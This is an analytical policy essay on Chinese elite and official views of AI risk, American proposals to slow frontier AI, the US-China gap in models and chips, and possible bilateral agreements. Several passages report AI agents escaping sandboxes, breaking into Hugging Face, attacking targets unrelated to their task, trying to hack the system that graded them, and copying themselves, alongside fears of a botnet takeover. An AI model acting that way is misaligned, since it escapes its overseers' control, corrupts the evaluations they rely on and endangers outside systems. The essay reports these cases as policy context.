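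Another *Qiushi* commentary, published in July under the pen name Wen Ping, supports the more modest reading. It described AI as in essence "an extension of human intellect" and warned people against idolizing algorithms. Wen Ping feared that people would give up their own judgment and become "data nodes", and wanted ethical reviews from research through to use. A machine that develops its own goals is no longer a tool, so the two articles rest on different ideas of what AI is. The editors may have changed their minds between July and November, but more likely they print a range of views within limits the Party accepts.

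Other prominent figures did not follow the November article either. Ten days later Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank tied to the intelligence services, wrote on the front page of Study Times that institutions were lagging behind technology. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he called for faster legislation on AI. He described the dangers of AI as deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms, and he wanted to use AI itself to watch for threats across finance, biology and computer networks. Fu is also an adviser, and he has better connections to the security establishment than Yao or Zeng. Leaders can easily find advice that China needs more AI because AI is dangerous.

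At about the same time, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked an American columnist for predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Then, in Hong Kong, Gao Wen and Gong Ke rejected a slowdown. When Xi sets a new line, newspapers usually repeat it and officials hold meetings to study it. That could still happen, as only two and a half weeks have passed, but the early signs suggest that the *Qiushi* article was permission to discuss the danger rather than an instruction to reduce it.

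### Where else the ideas could have come from

Diplomacy explains some of the texts well. Li gave his warning at a World Economic Forum meeting, and Xi spoke about human control at a conference full of foreign guests. China wants a large part in writing global AI rules, and seeming indifferent to the risks would weaken its claim to one. State media also use the risks for diplomatic ends. A Global Times editorial from September 2026, quoted by CNA, used the scientific warning to argue against American export controls. It said that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

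But diplomacy does not explain why Party officials received similar warnings in a study guide, or why Xi spoke of a double-edged sword to Chinese scientists. The *Qiushi* article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, which might suggest a message to Washington, but it appeared on the 16th, one of the journal's two regular publication dates each month.

New AI capabilities are a stronger rival explanation, especially for 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance against frontier models that escape their sandboxes (isolated test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems outside, according to Outlook India. Two OpenAI models had done almost exactly this to Hugging Face in July, so Wang did not need an adviser to forecast it. By the time *Qiushi* wrote about an intelligence explosion, Chinese companies were also discussing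 self-improvement openly. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and jacquesthibs quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

New models can also change who gets to speak to the leaders. Singer and colleagues note that Liang Wenfeng met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Zeng had been warning about extinction for years with no public sign of a similar invitation. Success seems to bring access to the leaders faster than warnings do, though Zeng may have had private access.

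The foreign debate is harder to separate from the scientists' influence, because they brought much of it to China. They sign joint statements with foreign colleagues and take part in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from countries whose governments find it hard to talk. A contribution to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* reports that Chinese and American experts have quietly continued such talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological dangers. The participants also compare terminology, which helps explain why a Chinese standards committee and a Californian laboratory now describe similar risks. Without people like Xue and Yao, Chinese officials would still have heard about Western fears, but mostly from American executives whose motives they distrust.

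Besides distrusting foreign warnings, Chinese leaders may find it hard to believe that software could be dangerous. Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, asked in the report summarised by UDN how anyone could convince a Party with such power over society that software running on a computer is frightening. Officials who locked down whole cities during the pandemic may assume that they could switch off a data centre. A Chinese scientist can explain to them in private, without embarrassing anyone, why this might not work. This may be the most useful thing the advisers do, but outsiders can almost never observe it.

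### What the scientists asked for and what they got

| Request | What the government had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rapid shutdown procedures for advanced systems (October 2023) | Asked developers of agents to improve their ability to intervene and block |
| Registration of large training runs (March 2024) | Required registration before public release, with internal research still exempt |
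| No AI that copies itself without approval or seeks power (March 2024) | Listed both as risks in a framework, without a legal ban |
| A Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (2024) | Backed CnAISDA, without giving it any known power over companies |
| A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees (October 2025) | Nothing known |
| A slightly slower pace (February 2026) | Kept the AI+ adoption targets |

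The scientists did best when they asked for something that already served the government's interests. CnAISDA gave China a seat in international discussions, and companies that want to sell agents need customers to believe the agents can be stopped. Some of the same people also asked for limits on frontier training, but those requests have led to no known decision. The October 2026 passage on slower adoption in labour-intensive industries showed that Beijing will sometimes restrain AI even when that slows growth, but the economists were concerned with the risk to jobs, which officials already understood and could measure.

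The advisers have therefore had considerable influence on what leaders and regulators say about AI, some influence on technical standards, and no visible influence on the speed of frontier development. Some of their influence may be hidden. Outsiders learned about Deng's comment on the 1986 letter only later, and a scientist could have written to Xi about loss of control last month without anyone outside the leadership knowing. But the consequences would be harder to hide. If Xi had acted on such a letter as quickly as Deng did, Chinese laboratories would soon have to report their largest training runs to some agency, and their engineers would probably talk about it.

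## Would Beijing accept a slowdown while it is behind?

A scientist who convinced Xi Jinping that AI is dangerous might still not convince him to slow down, because American laboratories are ahead and an agreement could keep them there. Chinese officials and newspapers reacted angrily when American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. But the most detailed of those calls included a request that Washington preserve the American lead, so the reaction doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a different offer.

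### What Amodei proposed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

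He proposed that companies take longer over each advance so that safety work could keep up, but not that they stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help because competition law makes some of this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

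Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. But *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep powerful chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. That would include acting against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use data centres abroad remotely. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times report, quotes his forecast that such measures would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

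Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed to slow down and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When Beijing replied, the American government had made it no offer.

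### What the Chinese replies attacked

Global Times answered first, on 13 September, with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Some later accounts credit the phrase to the foreign ministry, and Alberto credits it to Xi himself, but it was the newspaper's. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU.* (2026) describes the editorial in most detail. The newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, and it listed three measures as proof:

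- the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China;
- the campaign against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one;
- tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned.

None of the three is a limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

Guo Jiakun gave the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" reply the next day. According to Mint, he was asked about both the calls to slow frontier development and the claim that a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world. He did not say which he considered fearmongering. A Chinese diplomat would have to object to the claim about China whatever he thought about slowing down, so the reply is weak evidence that Beijing opposes a slowdown.

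The argument over distillation began before the essay. Earlier that month, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

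Chinese commentators mostly questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua linked his position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, pointed out that Amodei asked for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiang's remark appeared in a report that the Party's main newspaper also carried on its website, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another Global Times report, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's prediction that "No company will actually slow down."

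Amodei could reply to Xiang that he wants China to slow down whether or not it agrees. That position is consistent, but it gives Beijing little reason to agree.

Some of the people who would have to slow down are racing reluctantly. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog in September that AI would probably match him in his speciality within a year. He kept working because other companies' AI would end his career even if he stopped. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, which translates the post, reports that Chinese engineers overwhelmingly supported it online. A slowdown that bound every company would remove his reason to race. But he also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, so he is unlikely to accept a slowdown that kept Anthropic ahead.

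### The November essays

Ma's prediction proved narrowly wrong about Anthropic on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic continued smaller internal research during the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes. The company had also barred its new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days after training, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod that slows a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Ma has so far been right about Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October.

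Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal a few hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would move up one capability level at a time, after proving they had safeguards for the risks of the next level. Altman and Brockman do not name China or specify what governments would do.

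Altman and Brockman thus want a capability cap that rises over time, while Amodei mainly wants to slow the growth in capabilities. The plans overlap, since Amodei would also let regulators block models above certain capability levels until they had matching safeguards. But the difference matters a lot to a country in second place, because a leader that reaches a cap has to wait until the cap rises.

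### How far behind China is

The length of that wait depends on the gap, and published figures for the gap look inconsistent.

Most estimates of China's lag in months fall between six and twelve, the range Amodei repeated on 30 November. The research group Epoch AI compares the release dates of equally capable American and Chinese models, and finds that the Chinese ones have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months in 2026, based on scores in dozens of tests.

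Global Times prefers a figure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the best Chinese models 2.7% behind the best American ones in overall performance. Both figures could describe the same gap, although 2.7% sounds much smaller. If the best score rose by 5% a year, a model 2.7% behind would be about six and a half months behind. The percentage gap also shrinks as models approach the top of a test's scale, even if the weaker model still fails the hardest and most useful tasks.

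Release dates are also misleading, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Recursive self-improvement depends on the models inside a laboratory, which outsiders can't test. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

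The gap in computing power is much larger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the American labs should be about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that lead, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

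A 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only 13 months because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the previous one. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds a little over three months. On that assumption, an American laboratory that gave up half its computing power would lose about three months of its lead, and Chinese laboratories would gain about three months if they doubled their supply of chips.

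That is a large gain for a country six or seven months behind, and it explains why both governments care so much about export controls. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That same month, Trump approved export licences for certain advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended the decision partly on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued, an assumption that proved wrong within the year. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues for extending the American lead to buy time for managing the risks and to gain leverage over China in negotiations.

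### Three deals for a country six months behind

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms of a deal matter. China is six months behind the United States, and both countries advance at the same speed. One step is a month's progress at today's speed, so China starts at zero and the United States at six. Under an equal slowdown, both halve their speed. Under a cap, neither may go beyond today's American level, and China continues at full speed until it gets there. Under a third deal, both halve their speed, and American chip controls halve China's speed again.

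| Arrangement | US after 12 months | China after 12 months | Gap in steps | China reaches today's US level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Cap at today's US level | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 months |
| Equal slowdown | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 months |
| Slowdown with chip controls | 12 | 3 | 9 | 24 months |
| No deal, with the same chip controls | 18 | 6 | 12 | 12 months |

Beijing would almost certainly rank the cap first, the equal slowdown second and the slowdown with chip controls last. Under the cap, China would catch up in six months without having to develop AI faster than anyone else. A slowdown with chip controls, which is roughly what Amodei proposed, would leave China further behind than it is today.

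Slowing both countries equally would lengthen China's lag. The gap would stay at six steps, but each step would take two months instead of one, so the United States would have any new ability for a year before China did. If the new ability were breaking into power grids, Chinese engineers would be exposed for twice as long to a tool they could not match. They would also have twice as long to repair the flaws before the next tool arrived, so even the security establishment might find the choice difficult.

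The cap has a drawback for China too. After the first year, the cap would hold Chinese AI at today's American level, while a slowdown would let it keep improving. A development-first advocate who thinks only much better AI can replace missing workers might come to prefer the slowdown. A cap that rises as safeguards improve, like the one Altman and Brockman want, would partly answer this objection.

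Refusing a deal could leave Beijing further behind, as the last row of the table shows. Washington can impose chip controls without China's consent, so China might face both the controls and an American laboratory working at full speed. In the example, the gap would then be 12 steps, compared with nine under the worst of the three deals. Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using this kind of leverage in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They think China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently second, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

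The threat would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would lift the controls in return. After years of American restrictions, Chinese leaders expect more of them. Xi has responded by pushing for China to make its own chips, models and software, which weakens the threat as Chinese chips replace American ones.

### When a slowdown would be worth the price

China should accept a deal if (p₀ − p₁) × L > V, where p₀ is the chance of disaster without the deal, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss China would suffer in a disaster, and V is the value to China of the progress it gives up. If L is 200 times V, the deal has to reduce the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point.

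V includes both economic growth and China's position relative to the United States. A cap improves that position, which makes V smaller and perhaps negative, while chip controls make V larger. The same fear of AI could therefore be enough for Xi to accept a cap but not Amodei's terms.

Development-first advocates mainly dispute V. If AI has to make up for a shrinking workforce, and if falling behind is the greatest danger, as Gong Ke argues, every month of delay is a serious loss. They also expect a slowdown to reduce the chance of disaster very little, because they think engineers can find and fix faults along the way.

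Frontier-risk scientists put L so high that the other terms hardly matter. They still have to show that a slowdown would make p₁ lower than p₀, since extra time helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer.

The security establishment has a different disaster in mind. If that disaster is a foreign monopoly, as Chen Yixin's essay suggests, a slowdown that kept America ahead would make it more likely. Then p₁ would be higher than p₀, and the deal would not be worth accepting even if China gave up nothing by slowing down.

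Economic sceptics put V low because they doubt that further AI progress would earn back its cost, so they see little to lose in giving it up. People who worry about jobs have less reason to favour or oppose a slowdown, since existing models would keep replacing clerks while it lasted.

Estimates of p₀ also depend on what people have seen. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than staff at Chinese ones, because American AI is closer to the frontier. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the newspaper that an existential threat seemed distant. Smith (2026) concludes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that someone needs to make China "properly scared".

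Catching up may teach Chinese engineers to fear advanced models without American help. In August Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, said it had matched Claude Mythos, the model that had alarmed Beijing earlier in the year. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, and would also invest heavily in "extreme safety governance". If Chinese engineers learn to fear a model mainly by building one like it, they will become worried later than American engineers, by about as long as their models are behind. News of an accident reaches them sooner, though, and the CAC was warning about escaped models weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

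While it is behind, China also has a reason to let the Americans slow down alone. A disaster is most likely to start with the most capable models, and those are American, so American restraint alone would remove much of the risk. If Beijing expects Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down anyway, it can benefit from the lower risk without slowing down itself. That would become less attractive as Chinese models caught up, because a disaster could then just as easily start with a Chinese model.

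### What China did about nuclear tests

The Wall Street Journal summed up the Chinese position as catching up first and worrying about doomsday later. China took a similar approach to nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, which had not yet built a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the three powers' nuclear monopoly, much as Global Times now accuses American companies of wanting a monopoly in AI. China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

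Thirty-three years after that treaty, China accepted a much stricter one. It carried out its 45th and last announced test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

China's weapons scientists had prepared for a test ban a decade earlier. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two of the physicists most responsible for its bombs, warned the leadership that the superpowers might soon agree to stop testing. The Americans and Soviets had tested so much that they could keep improving or maintaining their weapons with calculations and laboratory experiments. A ban then would have stopped China before it had finished developing smaller, more modern warheads. The two men set out which tests China still needed, and the leadership sped up the programme.

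The scientists first responded to the prospect of a ban by planning more tests. China tested every year from 1992 to 1996, although the Americans had stopped in 1992 and the Russians before that. Scientists from the weapons programme also advised the Chinese negotiators in Geneva. China wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, and gave up the demand only in June 1996, in return for a possible review after ten years.

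This history supports the idea that China will accept limits once it has caught up, but China stopped testing while its arsenal was still far smaller than that of the United States. It had enough warheads to deter an attack, a few hundred at most, while the United States had thousands and had carried out more than 1,000 tests. If the same were true of AI, Beijing might accept limits well before its models matched the best American ones.

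It is less clear with AI than with nuclear weapons that a country can have enough regardless of how much its rival has. A few warheads that survive an attack can destroy several cities, however many the enemy has. But a second-rate hacking model may be of little use against a first-rate defence, and if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a level that is enough in January may be far too low by June. Unlike a slowdown, a cap would help with this because it fixes the level that everyone has to reach.

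China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 partly because it had finished its tests, but it was also under pressure. After France stopped in January of that year, China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing, and Japan had already suspended grants to China in protest. China faces no comparable pressure over AI, because no country has stopped developing it. The United States, the leader in nuclear weapons, stopped testing four years before China did, which suggests that an American AI slowdown could come first without ruling out a Chinese one.

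The Chinese leadership also listened to particular scientists. Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min had built the weapons, so their advice about when China could safely stop carried more weight than a critic's would have. The closest equivalents today are Liang Wenfeng, Tang Jie and Zhou Bowen rather than Zeng Yi. But unlike the weapons scientists, Liang and Tang run companies whose investors expect better models every year.

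### Would a slowdown help the follower?

Many Americans think that Beijing would gain from a slowdown, whatever it says. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The reasoning is that China would catch up if the United States stopped and China didn't, so Beijing should welcome a slowdown.

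ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would too. It compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models through distillation, copy methods that the Americans have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms and models to steal.

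This argument is convincing for models that do not exist yet. If American laboratories held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would wait about six months longer to learn from them. The argument is less convincing for a cap, because the American models just below the cap already exist and Chinese companies can study them. China would therefore gain much more from a cap than from a slowdown, and Leavy's warning applies better to OpenAI's proposal than to Amodei's.

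If a freeze on the leader would help China, the simplest explanation for Beijing's hostility is that it rejects the American terms and has not yet decided whether to accept limits in principle. The measures Global Times listed all concern chips, distillation and security. Even Gao Wen, who argued in Hong Kong against a slowdown two days after the November essays, accepted restrictions on systems that might rewrite their own goals. Xi's Shanghai speech in July also fits this explanation. After calling for human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about chip controls.

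However, Beijing could have tested the Americans by offering a cap without chip controls, and no Chinese official has publicly done so. Such an offer would have embarrassed Amodei and done China little harm. Officials may have thought it pointless while Trump was calling the danger a hoax, or they may simply want to go faster. Until Beijing names its own terms, the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that China would refuse a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, might well accept a cap near a level it could soon reach, and would respond to an equal slowdown according to how frightened its leaders were.

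Others expect China to sign and then cheat. Amodei says any agreement with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In the example above, if both sides agreed to halve their speed and China secretly continued at full speed, it would catch up in 12 months. If the United States cheated instead, its lead would double over the same period. Both sides therefore have reason to cheat and to suspect each other.

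China's record on nuclear testing is only partly reassuring. It has not announced a nuclear test since July 1996, even though it never ratified the test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force. American officials have accused China of secretly conducting tests with very small yields, which China denies. Even if the accusations are true, the ban still limited China's programme by restricting it to explosions small enough to dispute.

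Cheating on an AI slowdown would also be harder for China now than it would seem from the 12-month figure. A laboratory that secretly broke the agreement would have a sixteenth of the computing power and fewer new American models to learn from. The temptation to cheat would grow as China made more of its own chips. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while China was still behind, but that is also when Beijing has the least reason to sign one.

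## What could the two governments agree on, and who in Beijing would have to consent?

China has more reason to accept small agreements than a slowdown, and it has already accepted a few that don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Since 2024, Chinese and American leaders have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, opened a dialogue on AI, and agreed to warn each other about accidents.

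### What the two governments have agreed so far

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. A foreign ministry diplomat led the Chinese delegation, and the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and MOST all sent officials. There was no second round before Joe Biden left office. But Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons in Lima that November, and both governments put it in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can deny having made it. Neither side offered a way to check whether the promise is being kept.

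Later agreements are vaguer. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to cooperate on AI "guardrails", one of the few concrete results of the visit according to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026). In September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The dialogue is therefore not necessarily about the superintelligence that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin wanted to prohibit.

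China's foreign ministry published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Lee reports that during the visit Xi called for the two countries to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, while Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said before the summit that officials had discussed warnings about out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But the White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel or define an incident, as the Arabic news site Arab48 pointed out. In mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*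 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI and doesn't mention guardrails. In that sentence, Xi asks for more communication and coordination against the risks, and for AI to stay under human control. Xi may have agreed to more in private. But the two leaders had already promised in May to cooperate on guardrails, so Trump may have been announcing the same intention again. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist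 regulation".

Bessent then made a larger claim, telling CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and nobody has defined "major". Until China confirms the agreement, the narrower 2024 promise is worth more.

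The White House had also said the next exchange in the new dialogue would happen by November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate working session or the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the exchange. The Chinese account did include promises of more cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for relations as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

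### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

China says in its official papers that it prefers rules made through the United Nations, where most members are developing countries that share its dislike of American technology controls. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025, after Trump had flown home. He said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials have said the organisation could be based in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference there in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them poorer, as Asia Times (2026) reported.

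These countries mostly want access to AI through cheap models, computing power and training for their engineers. An organisation that provided this would spread Chinese products and standards, so Gao Wen and Gong Ke could support it as warmly as Zeng Yi. Chinese enthusiasm for the organisation is therefore poor evidence of caution. The organisation would also be a bad place to negotiate a slowdown, because hardly any of its likely members have a frontier laboratory.

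It could become useful after a deal between China and the United States, when other countries would need a reason to stop companies from hiding large data centres on their territory. China could offer its partners AI services in return. Beijing prefers to work through the UN but doesn't seem to insist on it, because it has negotiated directly with Washington since 2024.

### Five possible agreements

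The table lists possible agreements in order of how much they would require of China, from least to most. The third column names the Chinese groups with the most to lose.

| Agreement | Who would carry it out in China | Who would lose | Which positions support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Foreign ministry, CAC, MSS | Companies with failures to hide | All four could accept it |
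| Shared testing | Shanghai AI Laboratory, MIIT's research academy, TC260 | Companies whose models test badly | Frontier-risk scientists, many development-first advocates |
| Limits on particular capabilities | CAC and MSS, plus the armed forces for weapons | Developers of open models | Frontier-risk scientists, parts of the security establishment |
| Slowdown | NDRC, MIIT, CAC | Leading laboratories and their investors | Some frontier-risk scientists; economic sceptics have little to lose |
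| Pause | All of the above, plus provincial governments | Laboratories, chipmakers, owners of computing centres | A few frontier-risk scientists |

Under an incident notification agreement, a Chinese warning would have to pass through several offices. Suppose a Chinese company discovers that its AI agent has broken into an American network. The company would tell the CAC, the CAC would probably consult the MSS, and the foreign ministry would send the message. The company might delay because it feared punishment, and the MSS might delay because the details could reveal how it monitors Chinese networks. Because an agent can copy itself in minutes, the channel would be useful only if technical staff could send an alert before their superiors had decided who was at fault.

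Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, doubts that Beijing would share much after a serious accident. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, an episode of the Trivium China Podcast, draws a comparison with Covid-19, when China withheld information. China's defence minister also declined a call from the Pentagon in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Because an emergency channel can easily fail when it is needed, the two sides would need to practise using it on minor cases.

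The two governments also need a narrow definition of what to report. The World Internet Conference report that Zeng helped lead cites a count in which documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Staff would soon ignore a hotline that carried even a tenth of those incidents. A rule limited to models that escape a test environment and reach another country's networks would produce few alerts, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that such cases occur. The MSS and Gong both have reasons to want these alerts, so the agencies involved could probably start under the approval Xi has already given.

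Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is the least demanding form of shared testing. The two countries could also run the same tests on their own models and compare results, or test each other's models, which would require much more trust.

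China has people who could test models for dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* identifies Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research academy, as the members of CnAISDA that evaluate models for risk. Lee adds that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not share the results. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains some of the knowledge it tests for, so the two sides might exchange scores and descriptions of the procedure but keep the questions secret. Keeping the questions secret would also stop developers from training models to pass.

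American politics could end such an exchange as easily as the MSS could. From 1994 to 1998, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The programme collapsed after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

Limits on particular capabilities would be the first of these agreements to restrict the release or use of models. Both governments might, for example, forbid the release of a model that can attack a power grid unaided, or restrict it to vetted users. In China, the CAC could add the necessary tests to its existing registration system. Even Gao could accept such limits for models that rewrite their own goals.

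The greatest obstacle is China's success with open models. According to Trivium, about 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face, which developers make by modifying an existing model, now start from a Chinese one. MIIT and the companies would not want to lose that position, but Washington could also damage it. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră"*, relays a Financial Times report that Chinese officials had raised AI safety with their American counterparts and warned them against banning Chinese open models.

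The two governments might be able to agree on a trade in which China withholds the weights of any model that crosses an agreed threshold for hacking or biological weapons, and the United States keeps its market open to China's other models. Neither government has proposed this. It would address an American complaint, since Bessent says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models. It would also give the MSS a reason to side with the scientists against the companies.

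Limits on military AI would need the consent of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He also warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A rule that requires a person to be involved would change very little if an officer had only five seconds to approve a strike.

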